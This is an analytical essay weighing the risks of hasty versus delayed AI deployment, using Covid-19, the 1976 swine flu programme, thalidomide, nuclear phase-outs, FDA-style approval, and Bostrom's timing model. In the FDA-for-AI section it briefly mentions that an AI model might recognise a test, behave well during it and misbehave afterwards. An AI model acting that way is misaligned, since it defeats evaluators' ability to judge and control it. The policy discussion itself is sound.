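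The post concludes that people have a strong short-term aversion to danger even when they plan badly. A government might therefore ignore AI for years and then suddenly ban much of it. Whether this would help depends on how much time is left. The post acknowledges that the late reaction to Covid-19 would have completely stopped a virus with an R of 1.5 or 2, but would have been hopeless against one with an R of 8.

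One reader objected that people who stayed at home were protecting themselves, so self-interest explains much of their behaviour. A company that stops developing AI gets no such protection if its competitors carry on. People also need some sign of harm before they react, and in 2020 everyone could see the number of cases every day. If AI did damage as hard to detect as that of leaded petrol, people would have nothing to react to.

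The June post was also written too early to judge the whole pandemic. It notes that expert forecasters consistently expected fewer than 10 million deaths. The official toll stayed below that, at about 7 million, but the estimate of excess deaths mentioned earlier is about 20 million. The late reaction prevented the worst outcomes people had feared in March, but many millions of people still died.

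### Shumer's February 2020

In February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs a company that sells AI writing tools, asked readers of *Something big is happening in AI* (2026) to think back to February 2020. Someone stockpiling toilet paper then would have seemed odd, but three weeks later the world had changed. He thought people were now in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than Covid-19. As evidence, he cited his own experience of describing an app in plain English, leaving his computer for four hours and coming back to a finished product.

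In his essay, he warns about work rather than mass death. He expects AI to take over much of what people do on a screen within a few years, and he advises readers to save money and spend an hour a day experimenting with AI. He therefore uses Covid-19 only to illustrate how quickly things can change and how people can wrongly dismiss a warning as exaggerated.

Neil Chilson and Kevin Frazier of the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technology, called the comparison irresponsible in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing Matt Shumer got right* (2026). They argue that opening an essay with a pandemic that killed millions is bound to frighten people, and that frightened people press legislators to restrict AI. They add that the panicked behaviour of 2020 wasn't well calibrated even to a real pandemic. They see AI as an opportunity and give examples such as a father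 who used a chatbot to research his dying son's illness and find experts who could treat it.

They are right that the comparison frightens people, and Shumer has since said he didn't mean to scare anyone. But a frightening comparison can still be accurate, and examples of people who benefit from AI don't show that others won't lose their jobs. Their charge that he wants people to become "preppers rather than creators" is a little unfair, because most of his advice is about using AI more.

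John Coogan, who co-hosts a technology talk show, made a more specific criticism in *AI Is Not Covid*. He pointed out that Covid-19 cases did not grow exponentially for ever, because the virus ran out of people to infect. They followed a *logistic* curve, which in simplified form is:

*growth in total cases = rate × total cases × (1 − share of people already infected)*

Coogan thinks that AI has far more room to grow, but that ordinary people will experience it as a series of such curves, with bottlenecks and time to adjust. The mathematics is correct, but it does little to weaken Shumer's analogy. When 1 per cent of people have been infected, the last factor is 0.99, and growth is almost exactly exponential. In February 2020 the infected share was far smaller, so knowing that the curve would eventually flatten didn't help anyone decide whether to prepare.

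Coogan's other argument is better. Anybody could catch Covid-19, so it made sense to warn everyone, but AI will affect some occupations much sooner than others. Patients still want a human surgeon, for example. This is a good reason not to treat job losses like an epidemic, but it would not apply to an AI-assisted attack on a power grid or to an artificial virus, which could hurt surgeons as much as anyone.

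### Too late or too much?

In a September 2026 New York Times column, Thomas Friedman wrote that Covid-19 and the attacks of 11 September 2001 shared "a failure of imagination". Government experts had prepared for such events in theory, but few had really pictured them. He wants the United States and China to defend power grids, water systems and the internet together, and then to agree on limits for their own AI systems. He would rather be remembered for raising a false alarm than become the victim of a real disaster.

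Roger Bate draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same pandemic. In *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic*, he says he used to expect fears of AI to fade as fears of railways and bicycles had. Covid-19 changed his mind because, in his view, governments relied on worst-case models, treated dissent as a moral failing and turned emergency measures into long-term policy. He doesn't deny that AI may be dangerous, but he worries that only governments and international bodies could restrain it, and those are the institutions he now trusts least to give up emergency powers. The Spectator Australia's *No sacred cows* similarly complains that the experts who want to oversee AI did a poor job with Covid-19.

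Bate and Friedman can both be right, because they mostly describe different periods. Governments could have been too slow until the middle of March and too forceful afterwards. The delay may have made the later measures harsher, since a government that starts late has more infections to suppress.

| Who | Part of the pandemic | Lesson for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Krakovna | The years before 2020, and January to March | Institutions waste warnings |
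| Shumer | February 2020 | What seems overblown may be real |
| Friedman | Before the outbreak | People fail to imagine disasters |
| *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* | March to June 2020 | People react late but strongly |
| Bate | Restrictions and their aftermath | Institutions overreach and don't admit mistakes |

Bate gives no figures for the harm that any particular measure did. To estimate it, he would need to compare what happened with what would have happened without the measure. Some of the disruption during lockdowns would have happened anyway, because in many places people had begun to stay at home before their governments told them to. He also says that liability, competition and reputation restrain private companies better than anything restrains governments. But the Ethyl Corporation faced all three and still sold leaded petrol for decades. His warning about emergency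 powers is still a good reason to give any new AI law an expiry date.

Other writers use Covid-19 only to reassure. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls fear of AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. One of its examples is a pundit's 2019 forecast that a pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions of people, whereas Covid-19 killed 7 million over three years. This is a strange example of a false alarm, because the pandemic began within about a year of the forecast and caused an estimated 20 million excess deaths, close to the pundit's figure, even though governments locked down and scientists developed vaccines.

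Lind (2026), in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, argues that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with any threats from AI. One of his reasons is that AI is a tool with separate uses in medicine, commerce and national security, so he thinks it is a mistake to regulate it as one technology. This argument holds for a faulty medical program, which a medical regulator can handle, but it is weaker for a general-purpose system that could cause harm in all of those fields.

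### Did people worried about AI see Covid-19 coming?

Some people who worry about AI say that their community recognised the danger of Covid-19 before almost anyone else. If so, this would count in favour of their judgement about AI too. A good record can be persuasive. Rutger Bregman, a Dutch historian, used to side with the sceptics but changed his mind after comparing what each side had predicted about AI (*Yes, you should panic about AI*, Bregman, 2026). In 2021, for example, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo correctly predicted that by 2026 hundreds of millions of people would be talking to chatbots.

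The dates give little support to the claim about Covid-19. LessWrong is a forum for discussing rational thinking and the dangers of AI. Shops in several North American cities had sold out of face masks in January 2020, before the first LessWrong post filed under Covid-19. That post was cautious in tone and recommended vitamins. The next one followed on 5 February, three days after the New York Times reported that a pandemic was likely.

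LessWrong's best-known call to prepare appeared on 28 February, three days after the CDC issued its warning and San Francisco declared an emergency. By then, Canada's health minister had advised people to store food and medicine, and the American stock market had fallen by about 7.5 per cent between 14 and 25 February. On 25 February, an organisation linked to the forum was asking when to cancel a workshop, and the most popular answer relied on the CDC's guidance.

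Some evidence supports the other side. Dominic Cummings, then the British prime minister's chief adviser, later credited this community with convincing him that Britain had to change its policy. That shows the community had influence, but not that its members were first, because more than 200 British scientists publicly demanded tougher measures in mid-March, before the lockdown. Forum posts may also leave out what people did in private. Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher with a medical background, said in April 2020 that many people in effective altruism, an overlapping movement, had been ahead of most non-experts, but he thought they had been weeks behind the government's scientific advisers.

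The community was probably quicker than the average person and no quicker than the experts. Its members also made some of the most extreme overestimates, including the forecast of at least 190 million deaths. This record is at most indirect evidence about AI. Kokotajlo's forecasts of AI capabilities are better evidence than anyone's opinion of a virus, though being right about what AI can do doesn't establish that it will kill people.

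### The pandemic that never came

In 1976, American officials imagined a disaster vividly and acted at once, so Friedman's failure of imagination cannot explain what happened. On 5 February, David Lewis, a 19-year-old soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey, collapsed on a march and died. According to Nautilus' *How An Accidental Virus Release Triggered 1977's "Russian Flu"*, he had an H1N1 influenza virus of a kind found in pigs. Doctors found another 13 cases among recruits in hospital, and blood tests showed that more than 200 others had been infected. Experts feared a repeat of the 1918 H1N1 pandemic, which killed an estimated 50 million people.

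On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child in the United States". Vaccination began on 1 October. A former paramedic who gave some of the injections recalls in Avian Flu Diary's *Novel Swine Flu and Remembrance* (2026) that Ford, who had become president when Richard Nixon resigned and had never won a presidential election, faced one that year and badly needed a mandate. The paramedic promoted the vaccine that summer at public meetings, where many of the older people remembered the 1918 flu pandemic.

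The virus had gone by the time of the first injections. There had been no new cases at Fort Dix since February, seven months earlier. The colonel who led the investigation there later said, "We had shown pretty clearly that (the virus) didn't go anywhere but Fort Dix".

More than 40 million people had the injection, and some of them developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder of the nerves that can cause paralysis and sometimes death. The government stopped the programme in December. In a later television report, Mike Wallace of *60 Minutes* said that 46 million people had taken the vaccine and that 4,000 were claiming damages of $3.5 billion. Two-thirds of the claims were for neurological damage or death, and about 300 came from the families of people who had died with Guillain-Barré syndrome. One woman said that she had been healthy before the injection and was completely paralysed within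 weeks. (The transcript is in *The 1976 Swine Flu Fraud showed us the playbook we're living now*, a post that is hostile to the vaccination campaign and is not a reliable guide to vaccines in general.)

These are claims, not established cases. Unvaccinated people also get Guillain-Barré syndrome, so the vaccine accounts only for the cases beyond the number doctors would normally expect among 46 million people.

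The programme may have had a far larger side effect. In November 1977 Russia reported a different H1N1 virus, which then spread around the world. It was nearly identical to strains that had died out in the early 1950s, and it mainly infected people under 26, who were too young to have built up immunity. The virus could hardly have survived in nature for 25 years with so little change, which suggests that it came from a laboratory. The Nautilus article, written by an epidemiologist, argues that the outbreak was an unintended consequence of the American alarm in 1976, which had led scientists in many countries to start work on H1N1 vaccines. The genetic evidence for a stored virus is strong, but the link to the American programme is the article's hypothesis.

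### How the officials decided

Richard Neustadt, a political scientist, and Harvey Fineberg, a physician, reviewed the swine flu decision for the American health secretary and reported in 1978. They found that specialists had been overconfident in theories built on little evidence, and too eager to make politicians do what the specialists thought right. Hardly anyone questioned the scientific reasoning or asked whether the plan could be carried out. Officials also gave too little thought to how a failure would affect public trust in them.

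Two of their findings are especially useful for AI. In March, the officials decided more than they had to by committing to vaccinate everyone, when they could have ordered the vaccine first and decided later whether to use it. They also failed to say in advance what evidence would make them reconsider, so the plan did not change when the virus disappeared from Fort Dix.

This doesn't mean that the warning was foolish. The 1918 pandemic killed more than half a million Americans. If there was even a 1 per cent chance of the same toll in 1976, the expected number of deaths was more than 5,000, compared with 300 deaths in the claims, only some of which the vaccine can have caused. Even a vaccine that prevented only a tenth of the pandemic deaths would have saved more people on average than it killed. Stockpiling it would have avoided most of the harm to healthy people, though at the risk of starting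 too late if the virus returned, since flu can cross a country faster than nurses can vaccinate it. (How to weigh the two kinds of mistake is the subject of the next section.)

### Two warnings and a third

The officials of 1976 and 2020 made opposite mistakes, but for partly similar reasons. They treated an uncertain danger as if they had to either accept or dismiss it, and their political interests influenced the choice. Ford needed to look decisive in an election year, while British ministers later wanted to avoid restricting Christmas gatherings. Friedman cites a report that Trump dismisses fears of extinction because he worries that a slowdown in AI would crash the stock market. If that is accurate, his motives explain why he might ignore a true warning, but they are not evidence that this warning is true or false.

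How people receive a warning is poor evidence of whether it is correct, for the same reason. Suppose that one in ten alarming predictions is correct, and that officials ignore eight in ten whether or not they are correct. Out of 100 predictions, they ignore 8 correct ones and 72 false ones, so one in ten of the ignored predictions is correct, the same share as among all predictions. Shumer says that AI seems overblown just as Covid-19 did, but almost every false alarm also seems overblown. The failure of one prediction in 1976 is no better evidence for Lind's view that AI extinction is a panic.

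The Fort Dix virus stopped spreading in February 1976, while the Wuhan virus was still spreading in February 2020, and people knew these facts within weeks. With AI, the equivalent facts are what the systems can do, such as their scores on the virology test, and how they behave when safeguards fail, as in the attack on Hugging Face. A government that wanted to avoid both mistakes could start preparing now, for instance by training inspectors and drafting emergency powers. It could also publish in advance which test results would lead it to use them or to stand down.

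## Deaths from haste and deaths from delay

A government that decides in advance which test results will make it restrict AI will still get some cases wrong. It can allow something that proves deadly (an *error of haste*) or hold back something that would have saved lives (an *error of delay*).

| Decision | If the product is deadly | If the product saves lives |
|---|---|---|
| Allow it now | Deaths from haste | Lives saved |
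| Hold it back | Deaths avoided | Deaths from delay |

American officials made an error of haste with leaded petrol, and South Africa's government made an error of delay with AIDS drugs.

Deaths from haste are usually easier to see than deaths from delay. After the 1976 vaccination programme, for example, thousands of people could name the injection they blamed and demand compensation. Someone who dies because a drug is not yet on sale dies of an illness they already had, and their family may never learn that the drug existed. The public therefore blames officials for haste more often than for delay, which gives officials a reason to wait even when waiting kills more people.

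There are exceptions. The deaths from leaded petrol came from haste but were hard to trace. South Africans with AIDS knew which drugs they were missing, because patients in Botswana were taking them.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. The drug harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide. Many had missing or malformed limbs, and a large share died soon after birth. Grünenthal withdrew the drug in November 1961.

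Few of these babies were American. In September 1960 Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in the United States, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month earlier. Under a 1938 law, a new drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the agency objected. Kelsey thought the evidence of safety was thin and kept asking for more. In early 1961 she read in a British journal that some patients had developed nerve damage, and began to ask whether the drug could harm a fetus. Merrell withdrew its application in 1962. By then it had sent samples to more than 1,000 American doctors, and the FDA later counted 17 American babies with thalidomide injuries.

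Congress changed the law in October 1962 to require companies to wait for the FDA's explicit approval and to show in controlled trials that their drugs were effective as well as safe. Thalidomide was a poor argument for requiring proof of effectiveness, because it was an effective sedative. Kelsey had also stopped it under the old law, though only by objecting repeatedly.

Critics soon argued that the new law killed people. The economist Sam Peltzman wrote in 1973 that it had more than halved the number of new drugs each year without noticeably improving them. In 1985 Dale Gieringer, a policy analyst, estimated that waiting for new drugs caused between 21,000 and 120,000 American deaths a decade. He thought the FDA prevented only 5,000 to 10,000 casualties by being more cautious than foreign regulators.

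On these figures, slow approval causes more deaths than it prevents. But the second figure depends on the danger of the drugs that a less cautious agency would approve, and a single drug can change it. The painkiller Vioxx was on sale in the United States from 1999 to 2004, and a team led by David Graham, an FDA scientist, estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease there. The case shows that an estimate based on ordinary decades can miss most of the harm from haste. It does not prove that strictness works, because many of the patients survived and the FDA had approved Vioxx under the strict law.

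Some benefits of strict approval are also invisible. A company that expects the FDA to refuse a toxic drug may abandon it early, and nobody counts the patients the drug would have harmed.

### How many errors should a regulator accept?

The right amount of caution depends on the disease. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated it for 25 of the deadliest diseases in America. Trials conventionally give a useless drug at most a 2.5 per cent chance of passing, and a drug that works about an 80 per cent chance. In an earlier version of the paper, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) point out that these numbers came from other industries, mainly manufacturing. Rejecting a good product there does much less damage than denying a dying patient an effective drug.

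The calculation looks for the trial that does the least harm on average. In simplified form:

*expected harm = chance the drug is useless × chance of approving it × harm from a useless drug + chance the drug works × chance of rejecting it × harm from going without it*

The researchers estimated the two harms from data on how much death and disability each disease causes. They also counted the patients who receive an ineffective treatment during the trial. Larger trials expose more patients to such treatments, which is a reason to limit trial size.

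Suppose companies test 100 useless drugs and 100 that work. Under the usual standard, the regulator approves two or three of the useless drugs and rejects 20 of the good ones. If it accepted a 25 per cent chance of approving a useless drug, with trials of the same size, it would approve 25 useless drugs but reject only about two good ones. The looser standard is better for patients if rejecting a good drug does them more than about 1.2 times as much harm as approving a useless one.

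Patients with pancreatic cancer usually die quickly whatever doctors do, so a missed cure harms them far more than a useless drug does. Patients with prostate cancer typically have much more to lose from side effects.

| Disease | Error rate that minimises expected harm |
|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 23.9–27.8% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 16.6% |
| Heart disease caused by high blood pressure | 8.1% |
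| Prostate cancer | 1.2–1.5% |

(The figures for cirrhosis and heart disease are from the 2015 version.) The usual 2.5 per cent is therefore far too strict for pancreatic cancer and slightly too lax for prostate cancer. A claim that the FDA is too cautious or too reckless can't be checked unless it names a disease.

This calculation doesn't include the effect a weaker standard might have on what companies submit. If one useless drug in four could pass, companies would have a reason to test more drugs they doubted, and the share of useless candidates would rise. The true optimum for pancreatic cancer is therefore probably lower than 24 per cent, though it could still be far above 2.5 per cent.

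The FDA has since drafted guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine new results with earlier evidence. According to *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026), the agency treats this evidence as information collected before the study, while others would call it a subjective belief. Isakov and colleagues want regulators to accept more errors for deadlier diseases, which is a different change because a regulator can use earlier evidence without doing so.

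### Deaths from giving up nuclear power

Nuclear power is the best-known case in which restricting a feared technology seems to have killed people. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen, climate scientists at NASA, estimated in 2013 that nuclear power prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009. They multiplied the electricity that nuclear plants had produced by the deaths that coal and gas cause per unit of electricity. They also estimated that nuclear power itself had caused about 4,900 deaths, many of them among workers.

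The total depends on their assumption that coal would have supplied nearly all of the missing electricity. They estimated that nuclear power could prevent another 420,000 to 7 million deaths by 2050, depending on whether it replaced gas or coal.

As part of its nuclear phase-out, Germany shut about half of its nuclear capacity within months of the Fukushima accident in 2011. In a 2019 working paper, Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha used hourly records from power plants to estimate which plants would have run without the phase-out. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, and estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. At that rate, the phase-out would kill as many people in less than five years as Kharecha and Hansen attributed to nuclear power worldwide over four decades.

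Jarvis and his colleagues first estimated the total cost at about $12 billion a year, then lowered the estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion in the version published in 2022. Even so, the phase-out would be worthwhile only if it prevented very large expected harm from accidents. To save 1,100 lives a year on average, for instance, it would have to remove a 1 per cent yearly chance of an accident that kills 110,000 people, far more than any nuclear accident has killed.

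The German case is good evidence that a government can kill people by restricting something frightening, and that few voters will notice. To apply this to AI, one would first have to know what people would use instead. Germany already had coal plants, whose deaths per unit of electricity can be measured, but nobody knows how many deaths a delayed AI system would have prevented. The worst plausible accident also matters, since most of humanity would survive any reactor accident but might not survive an AI disaster.

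### Marc Andreessen's charge of murder

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) argues against delaying either nuclear power or AI. He wants the United States to build the 1,000 nuclear plants that President Nixon called for in 1973, and regards the rejection of nuclear power as perhaps the worst mistake Western society has made in his lifetime. On AI, he writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that letting people die whom AI could have saved "is a form of murder". His examples include deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire.

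Fortune (2023) replied by asking whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen had to say about the lives AI could end. The first question is less effective now, because in July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A superintelligence would presumably do medical research too, so such a delay could lead to deaths even if those proposing it don't oppose better medicine.

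Andreessen counts the people who die because a government holds back an AI that would have saved them, but not the people killed by an AI it allows. If causing deaths by delaying AI is murder, then so is causing them by releasing it too early. He is also wrong to say that *any* deceleration costs lives, because delaying some systems, such as a better video generator, kills nobody. Anyone using his argument has to say which system is being delayed, how many deaths it would prevent and how much safer the delay would make it.

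### An FDA for AI?

Some people want a regulator to approve AI systems the way the FDA approves drugs. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggested "an FDA-like regulatory regime for AI" to Congress in 2023, and other proposals would require a licence to develop advanced models, release them or run large data centres. Libertarian writers soon opposed the idea, arguing that lawsuits, professional duties and companies' own rules can deal with harm from AI.

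In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) take no position on whether the FDA's system is the best one even for medicine. They define *approval regulation* as compulsory testing combined with a veto. The company must run tests, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. They then ask what has to be true for this to work.

| What approval relies on | Drugs | The most advanced AI models |
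|---|---|---|
| A definite product | A particular molecule | Users can alter a model after its release |
| Little danger before release | Failed drugs stay on the shelf | Someone could steal a model or build a similar one |
| Known kinds of harm | Doctors have long measured damage to the liver, for example | Some harms may be ones that nobody has imagined |
| Tests that outsiders can see | The regulator follows trials as they happen | Companies publish incomplete and inconsistent records |
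| Makers who can't easily hide | Insurers, doctors and police make secret sales difficult | Small laboratories might hide, though the largest models need huge data centres |

The third row is the most serious problem with applying the pancreatic cancer calculation to AI. Isakov and colleagues could estimate the harm of a useless drug because they had data on diseases and knew roughly what side effects to expect. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can yet assign useful probabilities to the dangers of AI. They compare tests of AI models with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. An AI model, unlike a drug, might also detect that it is being tested, behave well during the test and behave badly afterwards.

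The attack on Hugging Face illustrates the second row. It happened during a test, so a regulator with power only over commercial releases could not have prevented it. To cover such cases, regulators would have to require approval from the training and testing stage, just as drug companies need permission before they give a drug to people.

Even the FDA often fails to get the tests it asks for. When it approved new drugs in 2008, companies promised 85 further studies, but five years later they had completed only 26. American agencies employ more than 60,000 people to examine banks, and Carpenter and Ezell note that AI companies face nothing comparable.

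Requiring a regulator's approval for each new product, as with drugs, would suit AI well. Drug companies make most of their profit from their newest products, so they have a strong reason to keep the regulator's trust for the next application. AI companies release new models every few months and would have the same incentive. They would also test more if they had to convince a sceptical outsider.

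Carpenter and Ezell don't think any of these difficulties proves that approval is impossible, and they reply to the libertarians that drug companies already face lawsuits and professional rules alongside the FDA. Lawsuits are also poorly suited to the worst dangers in the earlier tables, since nobody could sue after a catastrophe that killed everyone. In a 2024 draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Carpenter suggests that governments could try parts of the system without creating a new agency, because rules for AI may be easier to reverse than rules in other fields.

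### Nick Bostrom's risky operation

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for warning about human extinction, argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that people now alive might do well to accept a high risk of it in order to build superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, so he compares building it to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die.

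His first model compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average and that successful AI would raise this to 1,400, which is how long they would live if they always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Building it then increases life expectancy if:

*(1 − chance that AI kills everyone) × 1,400 years > 40 years*

This is true if the chance is below about 97 per cent. If AI would add only 20 years to people's lives, the acceptable chance falls to 33 per cent.

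Waiting is a third option, because safety research may lower the risk in the meantime. Bostrom calculated the best delay for different starting risks and rates of safety progress. A rate of "10 per cent a year" means that the risk falls by a tenth of its current level each year.

| Safety progress | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | No delay | No delay | No delay |
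| 10% a year | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% a year | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

The recommended delays are sensitive to how people value the distant future. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recommends no delay if the starting risk is 50 per cent and progress is 1 per cent a year. If people care 3 per cent less about each year than the one before, the best delay becomes 29 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good as life now, the best delay falls back to zero, and with a little risk aversion it is 4.4 years. Bostrom asks readers not to fixate on the numbers.

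The model also makes waiting look deadlier than it is, at least for the first few years. Waiting another year is worthwhile, roughly, if safety research in that year lowers the risk by more than the share of people who die because of the delay. With a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth a year, the first year removes about 2 percentage points. Bostrom gives everyone the same yearly chance of dying, which has to be 2.5 per cent to give an average of 40 remaining years. The AI would have killed a fifth of the people who die that year anyway, so the delay accounts for the deaths of 2 per cent of people. This is about equal to the reduction in risk, so the best delay is short.

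But 62 million deaths a year is only about 0.76 per cent of the world's population, because most people are still decades from death. Using that figure in the same equation raises the best delay from eight months to about eleven years. Eleven years is too long, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but the best delay would still be several years.

In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. Under that assumption, he often recommends building the system quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely. If researchers can test the system during the pause, the best plan is to let the results determine how long it lasts. This is close to what an FDA for AI would do, and it raises the same doubts about whether the tests are any good.

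In *Full speed ahead!* (Häggström, 2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that the paper's surgery analogy leaves out informed consent. A heart patient risks only their own life and can refuse, whereas whoever builds superintelligence risks everyone's. Häggström thinks the builders should have the support of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse for a chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom points out that the old and the sick might be more willing, because they have less to lose and less time to wait.

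A similar argument took place on the forum LessWrong, in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. A reader noted that people want the world not to end and want to live in a world they understand, and that a count of life-years leaves out both wishes. The respondent agreed, but defended studying one part of a complicated moral question at a time. That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but it means, as Bostrom says, that a government can't take the resulting dates as advice.

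*A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a forum post, found that humanity might rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. This is worrying if the heads of a few companies decide, because some of them may be anxious to see the results in their own lifetime.

### The break-even for a year's delay

One can compare the two kinds of death without assuming that anyone will live for 1,400 years. Suppose that AI would prevent a tenth of the 62 million deaths each year. Delaying it by a year then costs 6.2 million lives. Extinction would kill 8.2 billion people, so by the expected-deaths formula the delay breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by:

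*6.2 million / 8.2 billion = 0.076 percentage points*

If the delay lowers the chance by more than this, it saves more people than it kills. A greater medical benefit raises the required reduction. The last three columns of the table show the lives a year's delay would save on balance, in millions, for three possible reductions in risk.

| Share of deaths AI prevents | Break-even reduction | Risk falls by 0.01 points | Risk falls by 0.1 points | Risk falls by 1 point |
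|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0076 points | +0.2 | +7.6 | +81.4 |
| 10% | 0.076 points | −5.4 | +2.0 | +75.8 |
| 50% | 0.38 points | −30.2 | −22.8 | +51.0 |
| 100% | 0.76 points | −61.2 | −53.8 | +20.0 |

If a year's delay removed one percentage point of risk, it would save lives on balance even if AI could prevent every death on Earth. If it removed only a hundredth of a point, it would save lives on balance only if AI prevented very few deaths. Between these extremes, the result depends on both how much risk the delay removes and how many deaths AI could prevent.

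The total risk limits how much a delay can achieve. If the risk is 0.38 per cent, as the superforecasters estimated, a year's delay would have to remove a fifth of it to lower it by 0.076 points, which is a lot to expect from one year. At the AI experts' 3 per cent, the delay would have to remove about a fortieth, and at Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent, less than a hundredth. Someone who accepts Hubinger's estimate and expects even slow progress in safety research should therefore want the delay, unless they think AI would prevent far more than a tenth of deaths.

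The same calculation applies to longer delays. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, the AI Futures Project's proposal to wait until 2040 would lead to 62 million additional deaths on the 10 per cent assumption. To offset these deaths, the delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by 0.76 percentage points over the ten years.

A delay to AI would push back all its benefits, even those that would arrive slowly as new treatments go through clinical trials and spread to poor countries. If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of deaths each year, starting a year later would lose one full year of that benefit, though the people who lose it may die decades from now. A delay would lead to fewer deaths if researchers found the same cures without superintelligence, or if governments delayed only general systems and left specialised medical AI alone. Germany's phase-out would likewise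 have killed fewer people if gas or wind had replaced the reactors.

### What the sum leaves out

The calculation assumes that a delay makes AI safer, which may be false. Bostrom lists ways in which a pause could backfire. Work might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Chips could keep improving during the pause, making progress more sudden when it ends. A pause that comes too early might seem pointless and make people unwilling to accept another when it would help. If a delay raises the risk, both terms in the calculation count against it. But if Bostrom is right that safety research is most productive once the finished system is available for study, a year gained at that stage could be worth several gained now.

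The calculation counts every death equally, but most people who die in an ordinary year are old. Suppose that AI gives each person it saves another ten years, while the average victim of extinction loses 40. Measured in years of life, the break-even falls to a quarter of its earlier value, or 0.019 points. If AI could end ageing, this adjustment would disappear, because someone who died the year before the launch would lose as many years of life as someone killed by a hasty launch.

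Counting future generations would change the result much more. In an earlier essay, *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argued that preventing extinction is worth far more than any gain in speed because of the future lives at stake. With ten trillion future lives, the illustrative number used earlier, the break-even falls to about 0.00006 percentage points, and almost any useful delay is justified. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* disputes this conclusion. In his new paper, Bostrom counts only people who already exist and says he is leaving future generations for later work.

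AI might also affect other dangers, such as wars and engineered epidemics. It could help to prevent them, in which case a delay would leave people exposed for longer, or it could cause them without killing everyone, in which case a delay would postpone those deaths too. The larger of the two figures calculated earlier, an extra 180,000 expected deaths a year from epidemics, is small beside 6.2 million, but it would cancel out the benefit of an AI that prevented only 0.3 per cent of deaths.

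## From the size of a harm to its priority

Heart disease kills many more people than malaria, but a dollar spent on malaria often saves more lives because a mosquito net costs much less than a heart operation. The size of each harm is therefore not enough to decide which to work on first. A government or donor also needs to know the *marginal value* of each option, which is the harm that the next unit of money or effort would prevent.

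### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

People in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money, often split marginal value into three factors:

*good per extra dollar = scale × tractability × neglectedness*

*Scale* is how much good it would do to solve 1 per cent of the problem. *Tractability* is the percentage of the problem that goes away when its funding rises by 1 per cent, and *neglectedness* is the percentage by which an extra dollar raises that funding. Two invented problems illustrate how a smaller harm can come first:

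| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths a year | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Present spending a year | $10 billion | $100 million |
| Share of deaths that doubling the money would prevent | 10% | 10% |
| Cost of each extra life saved | $100,000 | $10,000 |

Problem A kills ten times as many people as problem B. An extra $1 million raises A's funding by 0.01 per cent and saves ten lives, while the same sum raises B's funding by 1 per cent and saves 100.

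A neglected problem may attract little money because nobody knows how to solve it, and then its tractability is close to zero. Neglectedness is also hard to measure for AI. Companies try to control their models partly because customers want reliable products. An analyst who counts this work as safety spending will find the problem far less neglected than one who counts only independent research.

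The average result of past spending can also overstate how much good extra money would do. In 2025, GiveWell, an American organisation that looks for charities that save or improve the most lives per dollar, generally considered grants if it expected them to do at least eight times as much good per dollar as its benchmark. Its average grant did about 16 times as much. Extra money would probably go to grants nearer the minimum, so it might do only half as much good per dollar as the average grant.

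Donors who can choose freely should move money between causes until the last dollar does the same amount of good in each. Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker, used this reasoning to explain part of its 2026 support for GiveWell's recommendations. It expected its contribution to bring the cost-effectiveness of GiveWell's least effective grants roughly level with the minimum it sets for its own spending.

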